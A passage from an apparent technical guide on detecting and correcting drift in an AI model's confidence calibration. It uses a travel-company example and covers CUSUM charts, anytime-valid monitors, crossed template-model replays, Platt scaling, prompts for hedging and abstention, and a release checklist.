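Some other warning signs can be spotted without grading answers. Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more of the models' inputs were missing or late. The study can't show that missing inputs caused the decline, but an assistant's owner can watch for similar problems, such as searches that return no documents.

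### Comparing periods at a fixed mix of questions

To remove the effect of a changing mix of questions, the company calculates the gap for each task type, then averages the results using the same weights for every period. Suppose visa questions rise from 20% of the traffic in March to 50% in June:

| | Share in March | Share in June | Gap in March | Gap in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa questions | 20% | 50% | +0.20 | +0.22 |
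| Other questions | 80% | 50% | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| All, at each month's own mix | | | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| All, at the March mix | | | +0.04 | +0.06 |

At the March mix, June's gap is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.06. The raw gap rose by 0.08, but only 0.02 remains when the mix is held constant. With 1,000 marked answers in each month, the margin of error on the adjusted change is about 0.04, so the company can't yet tell whether the assistant itself has changed.

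Both figures are worth plotting, because the raw one shows what customers faced and the adjusted one is for judging a release. A type of question that didn't exist in March has no weight in the adjusted figure, so the company has to report it separately. Adjustment also misses changes within a type, such as visa questions that become harder.

Discrimination also depends on the mix. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models of heart disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the original patients and 0.64 on new ones. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so those differences accounted for about a third of the apparent decline. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied a model that predicts which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. He simulated each month's outcomes from the actual loans and the actual number of early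 repayments, while holding fixed the relationship between the model's scores and the outcomes. The simulation reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUROC in one period and 70% in a later one. Most of the movement on an AUROC dashboard could therefore occur without any change in that relationship.

The travel company can also rerun its fixed set of test questions, whose mix never changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change, and about once a quarter in long projects. The company should also do it whenever a template is edited.

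### Rolling windows

Accuracy measured on a single day is too noisy to interpret. A rolling window reduces the noise by averaging the most recent days, dropping the oldest day each time a new one is added. A longer window can reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to show them.

Suppose the company marks 30 answers a day and the gap has been zero. A 7-day window holds 210 answers and has a margin of about 0.057, while a 28-day window holds 840 and has a margin of about 0.028. If the gap jumps by 0.10, the 7-day average will typically pass its margin after four days and the 28-day average after eight. If the gap rises by only 0.04, the 28-day average will typically pass its margin after 20 days, but the 7-day average will settle below its margin and may never stand out.

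Kopanitsa found the same trade-off in hospital data, where shorter windows fluctuated more, especially for the systems with fewer cases. A company can plot a short window to detect large jumps and a long one to detect slow drift.

Checking the chart every day also produces false alarms. In a stable system, a test at the 5% level gives one on 5% of days, or about 18 a year. With rolling windows the false alarms come in runs, because today's window shares most of its answers with yesterday's. An engineer who sees the gap outside its margin for five days in a row may take this as strong confirmation, even though the five results are based on largely the same answers.

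### Cumulative-sum charts

One remedy is a standard control chart, which raises an alarm only when a day's value is more than three standard errors from its usual level. This happens by chance about once in 370 days. But the chart is slow to detect small changes, because each alarm depends on a single day's value.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. The company first converts each day's gap into standard errors above its usual level, y. It then updates a running total:

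new total = max(0, old total + y − k)

The allowance k is half the shift the company wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. Subtracting it makes the total drift down in a stable system, and the floor at zero stops a good month from hiding a later problem. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold h, often set at 5. With 30 marked answers a day, the standard error of the daily gap is about 0.077. In this example, a new template goes live on day 4:

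| Day | Gap | Standard errors above usual | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.08 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.15 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | +0.08 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | +0.19 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | +0.15 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The total passes 5 on day 7, although no single day came close to three standard errors. The total was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the change began on day 4, at the release. The average gap since then, about 0.14, is a rough estimate of the size of the change.

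*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, compares the average number of points each chart needs:

| True shift, in standard errors | Three-standard-error chart | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For the travel company, a rise of about 0.08 in the gap would take 10 days to detect instead of 44, with a false alarm about every 15 months. Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. After a release or a repair, the company can start the total at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error from 10.4 points to 6.4, but shortens the time between false alarms only from 465 points to 430.

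These figures assume that daily gaps follow a bell curve and that the usual level is known. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, designed a CUSUM that works directly on single predictions with yes-or-no outcomes, such as an assistant's marked answers. For each answer, it compares two explanations of the mark: that the stated confidence is right, or that it is wrong in a way the user has chosen, such as the true odds being half what the model stated.

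An answer with a confidence of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Halving the odds gives 2 to 1, a probability of 0.667. The program adds ln(0.667/0.8), or −0.18, to the running total if the answer is correct, and ln(0.333/0.2), or +0.51, if it is wrong. On average, the total falls by about 0.04 per answer when 80% of such answers are correct and rises by about 0.05 when only two thirds are.

The alarm threshold is also recalculated at each step. A program simulates thousands of outcomes as if the stated confidences were right, then sets the threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. Franck and colleagues set that chance at 1 in 200. In their simulations, calibrated predictions ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm, while miscalibrated ones triggered the alarm after 14 to 43. With 30 marked answers a day, a 1 in 200 chance would mean a false alarm about once a week,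 so the company would need a chance closer to 1 in 10,000 and would have to accept longer delays in detecting miscalibration.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a program that tells vehicles from animals in photographs. The chart raised no alarm over 3,500 images of familiar kinds. After they introduced birds and planes, which were new to the program, it raised one on the 33rd image. The chart has four versions, each designed to detect a different kind of error, and only two detected the change. A company worried about overconfidence should therefore run at least the version that detects accuracy below confidence.

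The chart has to start from calibrated scores. Its total kept growing with the program's raw scores, so Franck and colleagues first converted them to match past outcomes. If an assistant is already overconfident, its scores would also need converting, and the company should then keep the conversion fixed.

### Alarms that stay valid however often you look

A control chart limits how often false alarms occur on average, but over enough years a false alarm is certain. Anytime-valid methods give a stronger guarantee. In a stable system, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level α, even if someone checks after every answer forever. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies these methods to calibration with a program called PITMonitor.

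PITMonitor needs a model that predicts a full range of outcomes, such as how many days a visa will take. When the true outcome arrives, the program records where it fell in the predicted range. A value of 0.9 means that the model had given a 90% chance to outcomes at or below the true one. These values are the probability integral transforms, or PITs, in the program's name. It then works in four steps:

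1. It ranks the newest value among all the values so far. In a stable system, every rank is equally likely.
2. Before seeing each rank, it bets on where the rank will fall, using a histogram of past ranks. Suppose it divides the ranks into four equal bands, and 40% of past ranks were in the top one. If the next rank lands there too, the bet returns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 times the stake. Across all four bands the average return is exactly 1, so in a stable system the program can't expect to profit.
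3. It multiplies the returns together. Nobody knows when a change will begin, so the program spreads its initial stake over every possible starting point, with less on later ones.
4. It raises an alarm when its total winnings reach 1/α. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, because a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

Spreading the stake makes later changes harder to detect. The portion reserved for a change at the 100th value is 1/10,100 of the total, so it would have to grow about 202,000-fold to set off the alarm by itself.

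Farran tested the program on 10,000 simulated streams of data, each with 2,500 values before a change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%, so it missed no change unless it had already raised a false alarm. ADWIN, an older method that compares recent data with earlier data in a window of varying length, did better on every measure. It had 0.9% false alarms and 99.1% detections, with shorter delays:

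| Change | PITMonitor's average delay | ADWIN's average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local at first, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor's advantage over ADWIN is that it guarantees a limit on false alarms over an endless stream. ADWIN limits them only within one window, so its 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to a test of this length. Page-Hinkley, at its default settings, gave false alarms in 99.6% of the streams. As Franck and colleagues point out, Page-Hinkley is mathematically the same as a CUSUM, so a CUSUM can give false alarms this often if its threshold isn't fitted to the data.

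The delay of 1,919 for local change matters most to the travel company. If a release makes the assistant overconfident only about visas, and visa questions are a tenth of the traffic, the other answers will dilute the evidence. A separate monitor for visa questions would avoid this.

PITMonitor detects change, not miscalibration itself. It would never flag an assistant that has been overconfident by 20 points since its first day, but it might flag one whose calibration improved. A shift in the mix of questions could also trigger it. It reacts more slowly after a long stable period because new ranks must outweigh more old ones in its histogram.

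### Adapting the method to right-or-wrong answers

Farran's test used simulated data with continuous outcomes and a neural network that predicted a number and its uncertainty. An assistant's answers are marked only 0 or 1, which doesn't give a position in a range. The usual solution is to add a random draw. For an answer at 0.8 confidence, a program draws a number between 0 and 0.2 if the answer is wrong and between 0.2 and 1 if it is correct. If the assistant is calibrated, these numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1.

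In the earlier template example, the edit left every answer sounding 90% confident when only 75% were correct. All the wrong answers would then give numbers below 0.1, so 25% of the numbers would fall in that range instead of 10%, and the ranks would shift. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the data are otherwise stable. But the random draws add noise, and the company can't use Farran's delays to work out how many marked answers it would need.

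A more direct option is to bet on the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Bet on Features* (2026), which covers range forecasts, multiplies the running total by 1 + λZ, where Z is an error that averages zero if the forecasts are calibrated and λ is the size of the bet. For an assistant, Z can be its confidence minus the mark, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer at 0.9 confidence multiplies the total by 1.45, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.95. If 90% of such answers are correct, the average multiplier is 1. If only 75% are, the total typically passes 20 after about 55 marked answers.

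Unlike PITMonitor, this bet detects overconfidence that was there from the start. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) outlines a similar scheme for yes-or-no predictions. It notes that a team can check the results after each prediction, at the end of a shift or after an outside event without raising the false-alarm rate. To ignore small gaps, the company can subtract a tolerance of, say, 0.05 from Z.

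Late marks can break the guarantee. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simple multiplication fails when forecasts look several periods ahead, because new forecasts begin before the outcomes of old ones are known. One repair restores the guarantee but makes the test much less sensitive. Answers to unrelated customers overlap less than inflation forecasts do, but the order of the marks still matters. If the marks for wrong answers arrive first, the total will grow even for a calibrated assistant. The company should process marks in the order the assistant gave the answers, and wait for any that are missing.

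An alarm about calibration doesn't show what kind of change occurred. In his mortgage study, Xu monitored the overall level of the predictions separately from the calibration slope. In data from 2016 onwards, the level alarm went off in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one unchanged since 2015. A separate alarm detected a fall in the unchanged model's slope three months later, but a test of whether the slope had fallen below an acceptable limit never went off. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that only the level changed for a model used in Polish intensive care, which came to predict too many deaths while its slope stayed close to 1. A template that makes every answer sound slightly more confident would mainly change the level. A template that removes hedges would also reduce the differences in confidence between answers,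 which only the slope monitor is designed to detect.

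## Tracing a wider gap to its cause and correcting it

Suppose the travel company's confidence gap rose from 0 to +0.18 in a month when its engineers released a new prompt template, the provider updated the model, and someone rebuilt the search index. The template is the most obvious possible cause, but the company can't use live data to separate their effects, because all three changes reached the same customers at about the same time.

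Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding assistant, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The length limit had passed weeks of internal testing and went live on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Engineers found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of tests on both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. One test showed a 3% drop for both models, which pointed to the prompt rather than the new model, so the engineers reverted the edit. The tests measured work quality, not calibration, but the same method can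 trace a confidence gap.

### Crossing templates with models

The company takes 1,000 stored questions at random and runs them through all four combinations of old and new template with old and new model. Everything else stays fixed, including the retrieved documents, the tools, the temperature and the method of scoring confidence. The gaps might look like this:

| | Old template | New template |
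|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| New model | +0.02 | +0.18 |

The new template widens the gap by 0.12 on the old model, and the new model widens it by 0.02 under the old template. The remaining 0.04 appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either change alone. A team that tested the template only on the new model would have measured its effect as 0.16.

The top-left cell is also a control, since it should reproduce the gap the company measured before the changes. If it doesn't, something else has changed that nobody recorded. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, possibly because of an unannounced change by the provider. The old model may also be unavailable by the time anyone needs it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends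 pinning the model version where the provider allows it, so that the company decides when to update.

Each combination needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In an example from Miller, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. When a replay tests two templates on the same questions, much of that remaining variance cancels out of the difference between their scores, so extra runs can help more. But treating 1,000 questions run five times each as 5,000 independent answers would understate the margin of error, so Chandrahas resamples whole questions with all their runs.

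Lowering the temperature would also reduce the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero raises a model's average score from 67% to 75%, so the team would be testing a different system from the one customers use.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to several systems at once, so it can be used to compare all four combinations. The first step is to test whether any of them differ, which gives some protection against treating the largest of the six pairwise differences as real when it is due to chance.

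A replay works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, and the log only has the message that followed the old reply.

### Matching the pattern to a cause

| Likely cause | Confidence | Accuracy | Claims in the answers | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, wording only | Wording score jumps at the release; score from a separate request stays flat | Flat | Same | Swap the template, keep the model |
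| Template, answers too | Wording score jumps | Falls among attempted answers if refusals become guesses | Refusals become guesses, or claims change | Swap the template, keep the model |
| Model | Either score can move without a template release | Can rise, fall or stay flat | Many change, in both directions | Swap the model, keep the template |
| Retrieved documents | Moves mainly on questions whose documents changed | Moves on the same questions | Change on the same questions | Swap the documents, keep the rest |
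| Question mix | Average moves, but not within each type of question | Same pattern | Same for the same question | Run the old version on recent questions |
| Grader | Flat | Jumps when the grader changes | Same | Mark stored answers with both graders |

Several rows can apply at once, so each has its own test. The documents are easy to overlook because the crossed replay holds them fixed, which hides any fault in the new search index until the team swaps in the new documents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after changes to the template, the model, or the ranking of search results, and after major updates to the documents.

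*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied updates within model families on six benchmarks and found that overall accuracy could rise even though the new version got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. None of the signals it tested, including the new model's confidence, predicted those questions in every setting.

A grader is often a model too, so it can change in the same way. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested model graders that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Newer versions lost some abilities, and one grading prompt led to far more losses than another in nearly every model family. If accuracy appears to fall on the day the grader's provider releases an update, the company should regrade some old answers before changing the assistant.

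### Why a replay needs so few marks

For a single question, the change in the gap is

(new confidence − old confidence) − (new mark − old mark)

If both versions make the same claim, they get the same mark and the second bracket is zero. When no claims change, the change in the gap equals the change in mean confidence, and nobody has to check any facts. In the earlier example, versions A and B give the same 1,000 answers. B's confidence is higher by 0.05 on 400 of them, 0.20 on another 400 and 0.40 on the last 200, an average increase of 0.18.

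The result is also much more precise. In two separate samples, most of the uncertainty comes from which answers happen to be right, and that cancels when the answers are the same. All that remains is the variation in the confidence changes, whose variance is

0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.40² − 0.18² = 0.0166

| Comparison of A and B | Standard error with 1,000 questions per version | Questions per version to detect a change of 0.02 |
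|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 0.019 | 6,900 |
| Same questions | 0.004 | About 330 |

The replay needs about 21 times fewer questions for the same precision. The last column assumes that confidence changes vary as much for a small shift as they do between A and B.

When some claims change, the company needs to mark only those. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers change: 40 from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right, and 20 from one wrong claim to another. The company marks both versions of those 100, which takes 200 marks instead of 2,000. If the changes in confidence and correctness are unrelated, the standard error rises to about 0.010, which is still about half the figure for separate samples.

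The company has to mark every changed answer, not just those that customers complain about. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and compared the results question by question. On a legal task with 49 questions, GPT-4o mini's answers went from wrong to right on eight questions and from right to wrong on nine, a net loss of one. In five of their nine comparisons, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. Some changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the travel company should also compare two runs of the old template. If 6% of claims change between those runs and 7% change between the old and new templates, the edit has barely affected the answers.

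With several runs per version, graders can mark each distinct claim once. If ten runs of the Severn Bridge question produce only "1966" and "1965", graders only need to mark two claims.

A replay without marks shows how much the gap changed but not how large it is. To measure its size, the company still needs to mark a random sample. Where both versions make the same claims, the company needs to mark them only once.

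### Reverting the edit

If the replay points to the template, the quickest correction is to bring back the old one. This needs no new design, and the company already knows how the old template performed. But customers had complained that its answers sounded evasive, and those complaints will probably return.

Reverting can restore only as much information as the old hedges carried. In the travel example, the old template included an instruction to hedge, and the hedges were useful, with an AUROC of 0.70. Hedges that models produce without being told to may be much less useful. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that, without any such instruction, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. When models answered a question that left out what it referred to, they mentioned the missing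 context or stated their assumption only 5.7% of the time.

### Refitting the map from confidence to accuracy

Another correction leaves the template alone and converts its confidence scores to match observed accuracy. The usual conversion, Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

Here c is the original confidence and p the corrected one. Fitting this to version B's 1,000 marked answers gives a = 1.66 and b = −2.75. For version C, the best any map can do is still to replace every 0.90 with 0.72:

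| Answers | Accuracy | B before | B after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The gap is now zero for both versions, and B is close to calibrated at every level. But the map hasn't improved discrimination, since AUROC is still 0.74 for B and 0.50 for C.

This limit applies to every map that only stretches or squeezes the scale. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. C's problem may be common in a milder form. In their study of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that assistants trained to follow instructions often state confidence levels clustered near the top of the scale,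 too close together to distinguish between answers.

Shen compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eleven small models, fitting each map with 200 marked questions. Temperature scaling has a but not b, so it can't move a score from above one half to below it, and could never turn B's 0.80 into 0.40. For Gemma 3 1B on school science questions, it cut calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, did about as well as Platt scaling on calibration error. But it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five, and in the worst cases into one, which turns a version like B into a version like C.

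A poor choice of map can make calibration worse. Zhao and colleagues fitted four maps on half of their marked answers and tested them on the other half. Platt scaling cut the error for Llama 3.2 3B from 0.568 to 0.008 on one set of factual questions, but on MMLU, a map that replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its band raised the same model's error from 0.176 to 0.232.

Each template version needs its own map. Shen found an average error of 0.157 when all models and tasks shared one temperature, and 0.072 when each combination of model and task had its own. That comparison used the same prompt throughout, but changing the template can also shift confidence substantially. Light rewording may matter less. When Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models, their median stated confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence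 more robust to changes in the prompt for the answer (average score 0.986) than to changes in the request for confidence (0.913). Even after a light rewording, the company should test the old map on newly marked answers before reusing it.

The company should fit the map on one set of marked answers and test it on another, because Platt scaling always brings the gap to zero on the answers used for fitting. The company should also log and chart the original scores, because an edit like the one that produced C would not show up in the refitted ones.

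A map also changes only the confidence number in the log, so customers still read "It opened in 1966." Yeh and colleagues' method rewrites the answer itself, using Platt scaling to decide how confident it should sound. For version C, this would add the same "probably" to every answer. Correcting C first requires a confidence signal that still varies between answers, such as one from a separate request that presents the answer as the user's own.

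### Prompts for faithful hedging

A company can also instruct the model to express uncertainty again, to try to get more informative hedges than before. *MetaFaith* tested such instructions on 16 models and ten question sets. For each claim in an answer, the researchers compared how decisive the claim sounded with the share of 20 repeated samples that agreed with it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average difference, with every level of confidence weighted equally.

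With no instruction, models scored around 0.5 or lower because they sounded almost certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. A plain instruction to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and its exact wording made little difference. In the paper's own method, a strong model writes a system prompt that describes the assistant as highly aware of its uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. This raised average scores by up to 0.24 over the plain instruction and largely preserved accuracy. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from the plain instruction in 83% of comparisons, excluding ties.

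| Faithfulness on PopQA, a set of factual questions | Plain instruction | Examples of hedges only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The example hedges account for half to four fifths of the gain, so a company could get much of the benefit by adding a short list of them to its template.

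A higher score, though, could come partly from a softer tone across all answers. By the paper's formula, an assistant that sounded completely sure of everything would score 0.5, and one that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75, as high as any figure in the table. The method also matches wording to the model's consistency rather than to the facts, so a faithful answer can still state a consistently wrong date with full confidence.

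### Rewarding "I don't know"

Some answers are so unreliable that the assistant should withhold them. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, designed a prompt for this. It asks for a confidence score, tells the model it will get +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". An answer with probability p of being right gets 2p − 1 points on average, so a model that maximised its average points would answer only when p was above 0.7.

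Whenever a model said "I don't know", the researchers made it guess anyway. This let them calculate the share of would-be wrong answers that it withheld, minus the share of would-be right ones. A model that withholds answers at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
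| GPT-5 mini, no instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, "say I don't know if unsure" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "say I don't know if unsure" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, no instruction | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.05 |
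| Llama 3 8B, "say I don't know if unsure" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.49 |

The simple instruction made Llama refuse almost everything, while I-CALM kept all three models usable. Each part of the prompt helped. Without the request for confidence, GPT-5 mini answered only a quarter of the questions, and without the payoffs it answered 76% and got more of them wrong.

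For GPT-5 mini, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56.4% worked better than I-CALM, with a lower error rate (32.3%) and better targeting (0.48). More than half of Llama's remaining answers under I-CALM were still wrong, since the prompt adds no knowledge. The questions all had short answers that a grader could check, so the results may not apply to longer replies, such as one about visa rules.

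### Whether more hedging only changes the tone

A sceptic could argue that a model told to hedge will simply sound less sure of everything. This does happen. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave models questions about images with "None of the above" as an option. They then added an instruction to choose that option when the visual evidence was insufficient. Averages for 20 open models were:

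| | Original prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "None of the above" when it was right | 25.7% | 37.4% |
| Chose it when it was wrong | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Accuracy on questions with another right answer | 71.3% | 64.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.02 |

Sensitivity measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question, regardless of how readily it picks "None of the above". Sensitivity fell slightly, so the prompt had made the models more likely to reject the options but no better at rejecting them in the right cases. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for stated confidence. Asking Gemma 4 to reason step by step improved its calibration on three datasets but did not consistently improve its AUROC.

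I-CALM's results for Gemini, however, are the best evidence that prompts can improve the choice of which answers to withhold, though the gain is modest. Gemini answered almost the same share of questions with I-CALM as with the simple instruction, but its targeting was better by 0.07 with I-CALM, so a general increase in caution can't explain the difference.

A correction should narrow the gap and also keep or improve discrimination. Replacing every 0.90 in version C with 0.72 only narrows the gap. AUROC will usually show whether discrimination has held up, but it can be misleading when a signal has just two levels, hedged or plain. It then equals the average of the share of wrong answers with a hedge and the share of right answers without one. In the image test, the equivalent average rose from 60.3% to 63.1% even though sensitivity, measured by d′, fell. A team that scores hedges as present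 or absent should also compare d′.

### The cost of too many hedges

Hedges on correct answers waste people's time and can make them reject good advice. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on a board they couldn't see. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the researchers described each piece precisely and hedged the placements they knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

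A real assistant has to place hedges without being told which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.55), people responded to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

The travel company can estimate how much extra checking customers would do if it hedged every answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, customers check 90% of hedged answers and 10% of plain ones. With half the answers hedged, they make 500 checks and find 185 of the 250 mistakes. If every answer were hedged, they would make 900 checks and find 225. The 400 extra checks would find only 40 more mistakes, because the newly hedged answers were already right 90% of the time. Customers who keep finding that hedged answers are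 correct may also stop checking them.

### A release check

After its own investigation, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. The travel company can do the same for confidence. Before any change to the template, model or search index goes live, it replays at least 1,000 stored questions, including 200 about visas, through the new version and the last version that passed, rather than the live version, which may already be faulty. Nobody should have used these questions while writing the template. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiment, rewritten prompts gained 7.9 points on the questions used to choose them but only 5.2 on new ones.

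The new version passes if it meets all of these conditions, with wording and separate confidence scores tested separately:

| Measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Control | A rerun of the last passing version gives a gap within 0.02 of its recorded gap |
| Change in the gap | Upper end of the 95% interval is below +0.03 overall and below +0.05 for visa questions |
| Level of the gap | The whole 95% interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05, from at least 1,000 randomly chosen marked answers |
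| Discrimination | Lower end of the 95% interval for the change in AUROC is above −0.03; for a two-level signal, d′ doesn't fall either |
| Accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval for the change is above −2 points, both over all questions and over attempted ones |
| Unneeded caution | The share of correct answers that gain a hedge or become "I don't know" is no more than 5 points above the share that lose one |
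| Missing scores | A program can read at least 98% of the confidence scores from each version |

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, and a company whose mistakes are more serious should set tighter ones. If A was the last version to pass, B fails on both the size of the gap and its change since A. C fails on both of these and on discrimination. If every one of C's scores were changed to 0.72, it would pass both gap tests but still fail on discrimination, because its AUROC would be 0.24 below A's.
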